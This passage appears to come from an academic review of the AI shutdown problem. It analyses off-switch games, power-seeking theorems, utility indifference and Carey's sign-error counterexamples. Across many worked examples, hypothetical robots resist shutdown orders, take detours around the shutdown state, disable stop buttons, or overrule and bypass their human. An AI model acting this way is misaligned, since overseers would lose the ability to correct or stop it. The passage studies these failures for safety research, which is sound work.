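Dardashti's main example is a 1967 theorem by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula about two kinds of symmetry. External symmetries involve changes in space or time, such as moving an experiment to another place. Internal symmetries exchange one kind of particle for another, such as protons for neutrons. If the two kinds of symmetry are completely independent, protons and neutrons must have exactly the same mass, which they almost do. In the 1960s, physicists hoped that combining the two more closely would explain the small difference in mass and unify particles that seemed unrelated.

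Instead, they proved a series of no-go theorems. An early one, by McGlinn in 1964, was purely mathematical and made strong assumptions. A year later, O'Raifeartaigh weakened those assumptions and found that some combinations were mathematically possible but physically unreasonable. One of them clashed with B because it did not always allow an operation needed in quantum mechanics to guarantee that measurable quantities have real values. Coleman and Mandula then worked within a theory of particle collisions and listed five conditions under which the symmetries can combine only trivially, without mixing. They called one of these conditions "both technical and ugly". Most physicists took this result to mean that the project was over.

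Within seven years, three groups had combined the symmetries anyway, in what is now called supersymmetry. None set out to escape the theorem or mentioned it in their first papers. Coleman and Mandula had assumed, without saying so, that Lie algebras represent the symmetries. An ordinary Lie algebra relates two operations A and B through the difference AB − BA. The new theories used graded Lie algebras, which also allow the sum AB + BA. Mathematicians had introduced these in the mid-1950s, more than a decade before the theorem. The proof was correct, but it relied on an assumption about M that was too restrictive and that nobody had questioned.

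The same scheme applies to the shutdown-button model of Soares and colleagues. If a fixed bonus makes the agent indifferent to the button when normal operation is worth 10, that bonus is too small when normal operation is worth 15.

| Element | Coleman–Mandula theorem | Fixed bonus for shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Combine internal and external symmetries non-trivially | An agent that shuts down on request and never has an incentive to affect the button |
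| Framework | A theory of particle collisions | A three-step model of an expected-utility maximiser |
| Physical assumptions | For example, only finitely many particle types below any given mass | The agent can influence the button; a press reveals nothing about what the agent should value |
| Mathematical structures | Lie algebras | One known utility function, with a constant reward for shutdown |
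| Background assumptions | None needed | The agent should still do its normal job |

Researchers have responded by dropping different assumptions. The off-switch game drops the assumption that pressing the button reveals nothing. Nayebi replaces the single utility function with five, ranked by priority. Someone could also study systems that do not maximise expected utility, or drop the goal and guard the button by other means.

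Dardashti warns that proving one goal impossible does not rule out a less demanding one, which may be enough. Suppose that normal operation is worth 10, the bonus after a press is 9, the chance of a press is one half, and blocking the button reduces the payoff by 1. The agent gets 9.5 on average if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it blocks it, so it leaves the button alone even though it would prefer that nobody pressed it.

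Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are best understood at first as "go theorems", which show researchers which assumptions they could change. If every attempt to replace an assumption fails, the case for real impossibility gets stronger. Critics of value learning cite a theorem on inferring preferences from behaviour, and its assumptions should be examined in the same way.

### Chameleon models

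People often repeat a model's conclusion without its assumptions. Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, describes this habit in finance and economics. A chameleon is a model with dubious connections to the real world whose conclusions people apply to the real economy without enough scrutiny. Pfleiderer rejects several common excuses for this, including that a model shouldn't be judged by its assumptions, that an assumption is standard in the literature, and that all models deserve equal standing until someone runs a definitive test.

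Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, object to Pfleiderer's proposal to put models through a "reality filter" before taking them seriously. They would rather test models rigorously against data wherever possible than reject them in advance, and they describe a method for such tests in macroeconomics.

Macroeconomists can compare a model with decades of data. Nobody has data on machines far more capable than today's, so claims about them have to rest more on plausible assumptions, and Pfleiderer's filter is harder to avoid. For claims about existing systems, Hatcher and Minford's advice to test the model is better, because researchers can do so.

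A theorem can be stated accurately and then used to support a broader claim about the world than it proves. Russell, for example, went from a careful statement of the off-switch theorem to the claim that robots will in general defer to people.

### The power-seeking theorems

Arguments for alarm can go wrong in the same way. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to seek power. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and an optimal policy is one that earns the most reward. In Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a small example shows how the argument works. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is an environment in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action.)

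An agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. It keeps its choice forever. Suppose each state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent cares almost entirely about the long run. Then each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and two of them require waiting, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of all reward functions.

Waiting also gives the agent more power in the paper's sense, which is roughly how well it could do on average across many possible goals. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, gives the definition for a state s as

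Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ is the discount factor. The average is over reward functions. The best of n random rewards averages n/(n + 1), so an agent that has waited has a power of about 2/3 and an agent stuck with candy has 1/2.

If shutdown replaces candy and there are a thousand possible endings, shutdown is the best one for only one reward function in a thousand. The later version of the theorem does not need independent random rewards. It shows that when the rewards in any reward function are swapped between states in different ways, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the side with more options as favour the other side. These results hold only in environments that meet certain conditions. Turner's post includes a counterexample in which, for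 one distribution of rewards, the branch with less power is optimal about 91% of the time.

Thorstad argues that such theorems give little direct support to the claim that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. An agent may have some incentive to keep its options open without pursuing it to the point of catastrophe, just as most people want money but do not rob banks. The theorem also counts reward functions without accounting for how one is chosen. Thorstad gives the example of a person deciding whether to help, mug, insult or murder an old lady. Under most ways of reassigning the values of these acts, helping is not the best choice, but this is no reason to expect a decent person to hurt her.

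Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them about equally. In that case, the number of states no longer matters, and the original argument about shutdown loses its basis. Or perhaps the agent would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

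This is a failure of robustness, because the conclusion depends on how finely the modeller divides up the states. The complaint about designers is less decisive. Thorstad is right that the theorem does not show that designers will choose badly, but researchers proposed value learning because a good objective is hard to write down. Thorstad accepts that there may be other arguments for the danger, including informal ones.

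Turner has become more critical of the result than many of its critics. In a note added in May 2023, Turner calls the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objects to how the post treats reward. In training, reward strengthens some kinds of behaviour over others, and the resulting system need not be trying to get reward. Counting optimal policies is therefore a poor way to predict which policies training will produce.

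A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, no longer assumes that agents are optimal or can see everything. It covers many decision procedures that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. This robustness analysis answers part of the objection. But the paper's conclusion is still about most settings of the parameter, so it leaves open which settings designers would choose.

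### Counterexamples and likelihood

A toy model can refute a claim that something always happens, because a single exception is enough. Rubin's example is the view that more communication among scientists leads to more accurate beliefs. In Zollman's 2007 model, a group can do better by communicating less, because misleading evidence then does not reach everyone at once. The model shows that more communication is not always better, though it does not show how much scientists should communicate.

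Two claims in the debate over off switches can be refuted in this way. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, some people saw no reason for an AI system to resist shutdown unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself. Others followed Steve Omohundro, who argued that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, or as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If they allow no exceptions, both claims are false. In the off-switch game, a confident robot bypasses an error-prone human even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself, and an uncertain robot defers to a rational human.

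A counterexample can refute a general claim only if the claim covers it. A hypothetical robot in a formal model can therefore refute a claim about what maximising expected utility logically implies, but not a prediction that every advanced system companies actually build will resist shutdown, because nobody has built that robot.

Rubin adds that a counterexample matters little in practice if it depends on people behaving quite unlike real people. We might then be justified in acting as if the general claim were true. The off-switch counterexample holds up fairly well on the human side, since a sufficiently uncertain Rob still asks Alice even if she makes mistakes. It is weaker on the robot's side, because someone first has to succeed in giving Rob the goal of serving Alice.

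To claim that an outcome is likely, we need to weight the possible cases by their probability, and neither kind of theorem provides those weights. In the table of Rob's beliefs and Alice's mistakes, asking is the better choice in 11 of the 16 cells. This doesn't show that real robots have a 69% chance of deferring, because the beliefs and noise levels in the table were not chosen using evidence about real robots. Counting reward functions has the same problem unless we have reason to think that training is equally likely to produce each of them.

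## What happens when the robot's reward model is wrong

The off-switch theorem assumes the robot already has the human's utility as its goal. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that if the designers get a single sign wrong when giving the robot that goal, the mistake is enough to remove its reason to shut down when told to.

### A sign error the robot cannot suspect

Carey adapts the game of Milli and colleagues, in which the robot may disobey the human's orders. In the original, the robot knows the human's reward function except for a parameter θ, which it learns about from the orders. In Carey's version, the robot has its own reward function, which may differ from the human's. It treats θ as unknown but assumes the rest of the function is correct.

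In the main example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that the robot's code has a plus sign instead of the minus, so that it values the risky path at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1.

A robot with the correct reward function needs the human's order. Without it, the risky path is worth −24 on average, but an order to take that path is strong evidence that θ is 0. Under the faulty reward function, the risky path is better than the safe one whatever θ is, so learning about θ can't change the robot's choice. An order to take the safe path also gives the robot no information about θ, even if the human repeats it. Carey's robot assumes that the human chooses the best action more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Because the safe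 path is never best under the faulty reward function, the robot treats an order to take it as a random choice, equally likely for either value of θ.

If the human gives the best possible orders, the outcomes are:

| Robot's reward function | θ | Probability | Path taken | Value to the human | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.45 | Risky | 2 | 0.90 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.45 | Safe | 1 | 0.45 |
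| Faulty | 0 | 0.05 | Risky | 2 | 0.10 |
| Faulty | 1 | 0.05 | Risky | −50 | −2.50 |

The total is −1.05. Carey uses a shortcut to show that it must be negative. The last row subtracts 2.5 and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the human expects a loss whatever orders they give.

### Adding a shutdown order

Suppose the risky path passes through a state in which the human can order the robot to shut down, which is worth 0. Unlike the human in the off-switch game, this one can't enforce the order. The faulty robot enters the state, receives the order, and carries on because it expects a reward of at least 2 for doing so. The game is still worth −1.05.

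Carey therefore hard-codes the robot to obey any shutdown order, while it decides everything else as before. The human now orders the safe path, and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. This yields 1 with a correct robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an expected value of 0.9. (The human can raise this to 1.45 by ordering the risky path whenever θ is 0.)

The hard-coded order stops working if the robot can reach the end of the risky path by a detour that avoids the shutdown state. The faulty robot takes the detour because it would obey a shutdown order and the human might give one by accident. The value then falls back to −1.05. If the human acts at random 1% of the time and has four possible orders, the chance of an accidental shutdown is 0.25%. The faulty robot expects 28 from carrying on, so the detour gains it only 0.07. When θ is 1, the human loses 50 as a result.

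### Paying the robot to shut down

Designers could reward the robot for shutting down. In the conference version of the paper, Carey (2018) sets this reward at 100, although shutdown is worth nothing to the human. The robot with the faulty reward model then shuts down, but so does the one with the correct model, and the human gets 0 in both cases.

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, sets the reward more carefully. The robot gets the reward it would have expected from carrying on, so it has no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. Carey tests what the paper calls a very naive version, in which the robot gets this compensation only if it goes through the shutdown state. If the detour lowers the robot's reward by 0.01, it stays on the main path and the human can get 0.9. If the detour raises the reward by 0.01, perhaps because the robot can reuse the button's parts, it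 takes the detour and the game is worth −1.05 again. If the robot is exactly indifferent, its choice is undefined. Letting the human break ties would make the robot defer at every shutdown state, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found a similar tipping point in simulations of an agent that runs a car factory and has a stop button. The agent left the button alone if disabling it cut production by 1% while the agent did it, but pressed or disabled the button if production rose by 1%. Holtman's solution is to make tampering use up resources that the agent could use to make cars. For example, the agent's core could require regular signed messages from a control centre and treat their absence as a press of the button. The agent would then have to crack the encryption or attack the centre. In Carey's detour game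 without compensation, a loss above 0.07 would be enough to deter the robot. But the robot measures this loss with its own reward function, which may be wrong about losses too.

Carey and Everitt later proved in *Human Control* (2023) that utility indifference works under four conditions. The indifferent robot must leave the human able to request shutdown whenever shutdown is needed, its earlier actions must leave it able to obey, every instruction must have some chance of being given, and shutdown must do no harm on average. A detour around the button violates the condition that the robot still be able to obey.

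### The conditions and the missing premise

Soares and colleagues also state their conditions for corrigibility formally, in terms of incentives. Carey uses four of these conditions: the agent should have an incentive to shut down when asked, no incentive to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, no incentive to cause it to be pressed, and an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

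| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does | Value to the human | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot may refuse to shut down | Refuses | −1.05 | Shutting down on request |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Shuts down | 0.9 | None |
| Hard-coded shutdown, with a detour | Takes the detour | −1.05 | Not preventing a press; building only obedient agents |
| Reward of 100 for shutdown | Shuts down, as does the correct robot | 0 | Not causing a press |
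| Indifference, detour costs 0.01 | Shuts down | 0.9 | None |
| Indifference, detour earns 0.01 | Takes the detour | −1.05 | Not preventing a press; building only obedient agents |

The evidence about robots building other agents is indirect, because no robot in these games builds anything. Carey suggests that the detour can represent a robot removing its own shutdown mechanism or turning itself into an agent without one.

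None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, because Carey drops its premise that the robot's payoff is the human's utility. Milli and colleagues' theorem likewise requires a correct posterior over θ, and the faulty robot's posterior stays at 50/50. The human's occasional mistakes also give the overconfident robot a small reason to refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves warned that a robot overconfident in its estimates of utility "will be difficult to correct".

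### Does it matter that the robot was built wrongly?

Carey argues that value learning should be judged by what happens when its builders make a mistake, because people need a shutdown button for cases in which everything else has failed. This answers defenders who object that any method can fail if it is built wrong. The theorem's guarantee holds if the prior and the reward function contain no errors, but that is when the button matters least. Carey also thinks errors are likely, because programmers will have to approximate Bayesian reasoning, and each approximation could contain a bug or leave out something important.

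Sign errors do happen. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward while a language model was being trained. The bug also flipped a penalty meant to keep the text close to natural language, so the model produced fluent but "maximally bad output" instead of gibberish. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) makes the broader point that no realistic model of human behaviour will be entirely free of error. We need to know whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in what the robot learns, because in Carey's game one wrong character in the code loses the human 50 points.

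The reply is still partly right, because Carey accepts that some part of the system has to work for the button to work. The disagreement is about how much of the system that is. Carey wants a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for programmers to verify. The robot should have no incentive to remove or ignore this module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the robot's prior, reward function or list of available actions is wrong.

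Carey thinks such a system could probably fit within the CIRL framework, so this is not an argument for abandoning value learning. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of the work, likewise calls for "additional lines of defense" even when a system learns its utility function. Holtman suggests adding an emergency stop to agents that learn. But the detour case shows that a working override is not enough if the robot can avoid it. Soares and colleagues were already trying to remove the incentive to avoid it. Nayebi tries to do this by ranking deference above the task, so that a sign error in the task reward alone could not outweigh deference, though an error in the deference term could still undermine it.

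Learning does not cause the disaster in Carey's game either. A robot that could not learn about θ would take the safe path if its reward function were correct and the risky path if it were faulty, for an expected value of −1.5. Learning raises this to −1.05, but only by improving the outcome when the reward function is correct.

### Checking the model before trusting it

Milli and colleagues had already proposed using an initial period of obedience, which they call policy mixing, to check for misspecification. In their simulations with a trial period of ten orders, the check helped robots whose models left out features the human cared about, and did not hurt performance when the model was complete.

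This check should catch Carey's sign error if the game is repeated. When θ is 1, the human keeps ordering the safe path, which is never best under the faulty robot's model. The robot would detect the mismatch and remain obedient. When θ is 0, the check would miss the error, but the error does no harm in that case.

Carey's counterexample to policy mixing therefore uses a different mistake. A human repeatedly chooses a better action over a worse one, but the robot's model records both as the same action. Its predictions look perfect, so after the trial period it starts to act for itself, and it always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently. The example requires a robot that can perform either action on command but whose model cannot tell them apart. This combination is odd, but it could arise if separate software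 handled acting and modelling. The example shows that a robot can pass the check and still have some errors, but it does not show that the check is useless.

### How much depends on the numbers

If q is the chance of a sign error and L is the loss when θ is 1, the game without a shutdown option is worth

1.5 − q(L + 1)/2

to a human who gives the best orders. The value is negative when q is greater than 3/(L + 1). With a loss of 50, the break-even error rate is about 5.9%, so Carey's 10% gives a negative value but 5% would not. With a loss of 2,999, the break-even rate is 0.1%. The negative total is therefore a result of Carey's choice of numbers, but larger losses would make much rarer errors just as serious. The faulty robot's refusal to shut down does not depend on q at all, because it refuses however unlikely the error was.

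The robot's refusal to obey depends much more on how certain it is. Suppose the faulty robot gives the minus sign a 1% probability of being correct and thinks the human acts at random 1% of the time. The human then orders the safe path, an order with probability 0.995 if the minus sign is correct and θ is 1, and 0.005 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the minus sign is correct and θ is 1 rises from 0.5% to 50%. The robot now values the risky path at about −11 and takes the safe one. With this 1% doubt, the game is worth 1.5 again. If the human can follow up with a shutdown order, the robot will obey that order even if it gives the minus sign only a 1 in 50,000 chance of being correct.

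The result also depends on which values of θ the robot considers. At θ = −1, the faulty function values the risky path at −50. If the robot considered that value of θ possible, it would infer from an order to take the safe path that θ is −1. It would be wrong about θ but do exactly what the human wanted. The sign error is harmful only because the robot considers no value of θ that would compensate for it.

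Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous. Thorstad holds that anyone who expects agents to ignore this evidence must defend the assumption that those agents are "badly confused" about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Carey's game shows that a robot can aim to serve the human and still be confused in this way, but it gives no reason to think that such confusion is common.

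Carey would reply that the robot needs to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far harder than adding 1% of doubt. The 1% works in the example because it is assigned to the true reward function. If the designers had spread it over a hundred other possible mistakes and left out the sign error, the human's orders might not have corrected the robot. Errors outside the reward function can also cause harm. In an example from Carey and Everitt, a robot distorts the human's reports of what they want and then tries to decode them. If it is wrong about how its interference changes the reports, the human's expected utility is −2/3. If the robot instead leaves the reports alone and obeys them, the human's expected utility is 2/3, whether or not the robot's model of the human is correct.

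## Changing the game's other assumptions one at a time

Carey's robot goes wrong because its designers gave it the wrong reward function. Other researchers keep the robot's goal correct and change something else about the off-switch game, such as how long it lasts or what the human can see. In most of these versions, the robot sometimes stops deferring. That violates the strict definition of corrigibility, but it does not always leave the human worse off. Nayebi proves that a robot can meet the conditions for corrigibility in a single round and still give the human a negative expected payoff, and that a robot can violate those conditions and still benefit the human on average.

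### Playing more than once

In the original game, a robot that shuts down gives up nothing, because there is no later round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) lets the game run for many rounds and gives the robot several actions. The robot can skip a round without shutting down. It also has to carry out shutdown orders itself, so it can ignore them.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and in each round Rob can book either a hotel or a restaurant. He proposes the hotel, and Alice, who never errs, tells him to shut off. He now knows that hotels are bad for her but has learned nothing about restaurants. If he thinks a restaurant is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 points a round, there is a 60% chance that restaurants are worth booking, and if they are, they are worth 30 points a round on average. Staying on to ask about them therefore has an expected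 value of 0.6 × 30 × 99 = 1,782 points, while shutting down is worth 0. So instead of shutting down, Rob skips the round and asks about restaurants in the next one.

Repeating the game makes it more realistic, since few people want an assistant for a single decision. The failure is mild, because Rob drops the booking Alice rejected and keeps asking. Freedman and Gleave find that their disobedient robots typically fail in this cautious way, and suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Alice loses only if she had a reason for her order that the game leaves out, such as a suspicion that Rob is faulty.

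Part of the trouble is that Alice has only two answers, so she cannot reject one plan without shutting off a useful assistant. Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", which means that Rob should stay on but not go ahead with the plan. A rational Alice says "wait" whenever some other action would be worth taking. If she says "shut off", Rob can conclude that nothing he could do is worth more than 0, so he has no reason to stay on.

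This repair is also fragile. If Alice says "shut off" when she means "wait" one time in a hundred, there is still a 1.5% chance that restaurants are worth booking after she tells Rob to shut off. Staying on to check is then worth about 44 points. Any chance of a mix-up gives Rob some reason to stay on, as long as he loses no points by asking questions.

### Longer plans and human mistakes

In the repeated game, Rob can ask Alice to approve a whole plan, including what he will do after each of her later answers. Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes about long plans than about single actions. A robot that knows this will overrule people more often.

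A result from Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, helps to check this argument. They use the noisily rational human, with noise level β, and a robot whose belief about an action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot defers if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

With σ = 20 and β = 10, the robot asks about any action it expects to be worth between −20 and 20. Doubling β halves that range.

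Longer plans do not necessarily make a robot less deferential. Suppose a plan has n independent steps, each with the same mean and variance. The plan's mean and variance are both n times those of a single step, so n cancels out and length alone makes no difference to deference. Deference falls only if β rises with length, as Freedman and Gleave assume. If instead one unknown preference determines the value of every step, the plan's variance is n² times that of a single step, and the robot has more reason to ask about a long plan as long as β rises more slowly than n.

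Rob helps Alice by overruling a mistaken order if he knows how she errs. A commenter on the post likewise argued that human irrationality does little damage if the robot models it correctly, and that the serious problem is a wrong model.

Freedman and Gleave propose fixing this by having the human approve only plans that ask about one small action at a time. The same reader objected that small actions can be hard to judge too. Someone asked to approve each bit that an AI system sends over the internet wouldn't know what the bits do. One of the authors agreed that choosing the right scale for actions is an unsolved problem. The original work on assistance games treats making paperclips as a single action, but it could as easily have used building a paperclip factory or bending a piece of wire.

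### When questions cost something

Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before every small action, such as picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would be safe, but it would ask so many questions that it would be practically useless.

The hotel example shows when Rob would stop asking. When he would otherwise book, the gain from asking was L²/200, where L is the largest loss he thought possible. If each question lowers Alice's payoff by c points, he asks only when L is greater than √(200c). That threshold is about 14 when c is 1 and about 7 when c is a quarter.

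This change is realistic, and when the stakes are small it produces the behaviour most people would want. Rob picks up the mug without asking, but he still stops if Alice tells him to. The same rule can be dangerous when a disaster is unlikely. Suppose Rob thinks an action has a one in a thousand chance of making Alice lose 500 points. By his estimate, asking first would save her 0.5 points on average, so he won't ask if a question makes her lose 1 point. If the true chance is one in a hundred, asking would have saved her 5 points on average. Whether not asking is harmful depends on how accurately Rob estimates the chance of rare outcomes.

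Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also add a penalty for messages. A robot that is certain what the human wants then never asks, even if the human is perfectly rational. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise messages. That would restore the robot's incentive to ask, but only by hiding from it a real burden on Alice, who would still have to answer the question about the mug.

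### Misleading answers

Alice's answer may not reflect what she wants. Neth suggests that Rob may mishear her, or that she may be lying or deceiving herself. In Neth's version of the game, her answer is wrong with probability ε, however much is at stake.

Take the confident Rob, whose belief about the hotel runs evenly from −10 to 90. A good booking, which has a 90% chance, is worth 45 on average, and a bad one −5. If Rob defers, a good booking goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε. Deferring is therefore worth

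0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) + 0.1 × (−5) × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking outright is worth 40, so Rob does better by asking only if ε is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 31% when his belief runs from −40 to 60, and about 0.01% when it runs from −1 to 99.

Rob could also listen to Alice without promising to obey. Suppose ε is 2% and she says no. Rob is now 84% sure that she does not want the hotel. But a booking she wants is worth 45 on average and one she doesn't want is worth −5, so booking is still worth about 2.8, and he books it anyway. He would book whichever answer she gave, so listening is worth exactly 40, the same as not asking.

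Misleading answers are common enough that a realistic model should allow for them. Overruling Alice is good for her on average if Rob's prior is accurate, but Neth worries that the prior may be wrong. The off-switch game was attractive because it spared designers from specifying the right objective, but now they have to specify the right prior, which is presumably just as hard. The stakes can also be much higher than a hotel bill. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that will permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough in the plan and doubts that asking would reveal what people really want, it may go ahead without asking.

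If the only problem is a bad line, Rob can ask again after a no and obey only if he hears a second. With ε at 2% and independent errors, he would drop a good booking only 0.04% of the time. Asking would then be worth about 40.46, more than booking outright. Asking again does not help if Alice is deceiving herself, because she will give the same wrong answer twice. Benavoli and colleagues show that the human in an assistance game generally does best not to lie deliberately, since the robot is trying to get what the human wants.

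### Refusing free information

Good's theorem about free evidence covers only agents that maximise expected utility. Neth gives risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, as one exception. Agents that follow this theory may avoid evidence because it could mislead them.

Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 40 or −100 to Alice, and that her answer is right 90% of the time. A robot that asks and follows her answer has a 45% chance of 40, a 50% chance of 0 and a 5% chance of −100. The expected utility is 13, so an ordinary maximiser asks. A risk-weighted robot starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If the function squares that chance, asking is worth

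−100 + 0.95² × 100 + 0.45² × 40 = −1.65

Dropping the plan without asking is worth 0, so the robot does not ask. It can't avoid this by asking and then ignoring a yes, because it can foresee that it would go ahead after a yes, when going ahead would be worth −100 + 0.9² × 140 = 13.4.

Here the refusal is harmless, because the robot does nothing. But if carrying on is the safe option and stopping is the risky one, the same calculation leads the robot to carry on without asking. Designers could avoid the problem by not building risk-weighted agents, as a referee suggested to Neth. Neth considers this reasonable but sees a drawback, because many people are sensitive to risk and may want their machines to be too.

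Even a robot that maximises expected utility may refuse to listen if it doubts its own reasoning. Neth argues that advanced systems should have some such doubt, because they are physical systems whose updating can go wrong. Suppose Alice never errs, but there is a probability δ that the confident Rob will muddle her answer and do the opposite. Listening is then worth 40.5 − 41δ, the same formula as for misleading answers. If δ is above about 1.2%, Rob books without listening.

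One repair is to make Alice's decision take effect directly, as in the original game, so that Rob cannot misinterpret it. He may still refuse to ask her, because her decision itself could be wrong.

### What the human cannot see

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each player information that the other lacks. In their main example, the human wants to delete some files, and the assistant has written code to do it. With Alice and Rob in these roles, Alice knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and Rob knows whether his code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

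| Alice's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If Rob always asks, Alice has to decide without knowing which code he has written. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she approves, and their expected payoff is 1. If Rob instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the payoff rises to 1.75, the best they can achieve. Rob then bypasses Alice half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and he shares her goal.

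It seems natural to fix this by giving Alice more information, but that can make Rob ask less. Another example from Garber and colleagues has three equally likely system versions and two equally likely types of code:

| Alice's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If Alice sees only the first digit of the version number, Rob should always ask. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, she also approves on version 1.1, and always asking is worth 7/6. But she still refuses on version 1.0, in case Rob has written code B. If Rob runs code A without asking, he gains the 1 point she would have turned down on version 1.0, and no other outcome changes. This raises the expected payoff to 4/3, so he should now ask only about code B.

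More communication can have the same effect. If Rob can describe everything he has seen, there is always a best strategy in which he defers. In the file-deletion example, he only has to say "legacy" or "modern", which raises the payoff to 2. But when his vocabulary is limited, adding to it can make him defer less. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that, for any number of available messages, there is a game in which adding one more turns a robot that always asks into one that almost never does. Extra messages never lower the payoff when both sides play optimally, because the players can ignore them, but the best way to use a new message may involve asking less often.

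Unequal information is realistic, especially for systems that process far more data than people can, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often examples like theirs arise in practice. Measured by the game's payoff, the failure is not harmful, because Rob bypasses Alice only when this raises her expected payoff. But Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so a robot that avoids shutdown to raise the payoff could do harm.

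One fix is for the robot to disclose everything it knows. Another is to rank deference above the task, as Nayebi does, so that the robot waits whatever each side knows. In the file-deletion example, a robot that always waits and cannot send messages earns 1 instead of 1.75. If it can tell Alice which code it has written, it earns 2 and loses nothing by deferring.

### Learning from a record of choices

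In all these versions, the robot starts with a ready-made belief about what the human wants. The signalling game by Benavoli and colleagues has it form that belief from data. The human sends a record of choices, such as which of two risottos tastes better, and the robot uses it to estimate probabilities for the human's whole utility function. It can then carry out a new proposal, keep things as they are, or defer to the human. The results are as follows:

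| | Robot certain of the human's utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Depends on the uncertainty and the errors |

These match the findings of the original off-switch paper, so those findings are robust to a more realistic account of how the robot learns.

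Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, to compare four ways of estimating the utility function. A robot that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots using the other three methods, which tracked uncertainty, sometimes deferred and made similar decisions to one another, even though some of the methods were cruder than others. This partly answers Neth's worry that exact updating is intractable, since rough approximations worked well in this small problem.

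Benavoli and colleagues interpret a robot's failure to defer as disabling its off switch. But a robot that acts without asking might still stop when told to. A failure to defer is also not always harmful. In their theorem, the robot that is certain knows the human's utility correctly, so it picks the better option. The robot with a single best estimate is just as certain but may be wrong, and then it has no reason to let anyone correct it. Designers can reduce this danger by having the robot keep track of its uncertainty.

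### Options that a person cannot rank

Alice might be unable to say whether she wants the hotel, even if she knows everything about it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops the assumption that a single number can express how good an option is for someone. A person with incomplete preferences may find neither of two options better without finding them equally good.

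Suppose the hotel is worth 10 to Alice in comfort and −8 in savings, and she has no settled view of how to trade one off against the other. If Rob insists on a yes or no, she has to weigh them afresh each time. If her weight on comfort varies around one half with a standard deviation of 0.1, she will say yes about 71% of the time. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will take some of her answers for mistakes. If the robot is certain that the correct weight is one half, it values the booking at 1, treats every no as an error and books without asking.

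This concern is realistic because developers usually train language models on people's choices between two answers, without letting people say that they can't compare them. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure "flawed from the start". The failure can also be harmful, since the robot imposes a trade-off that Alice never settled on.

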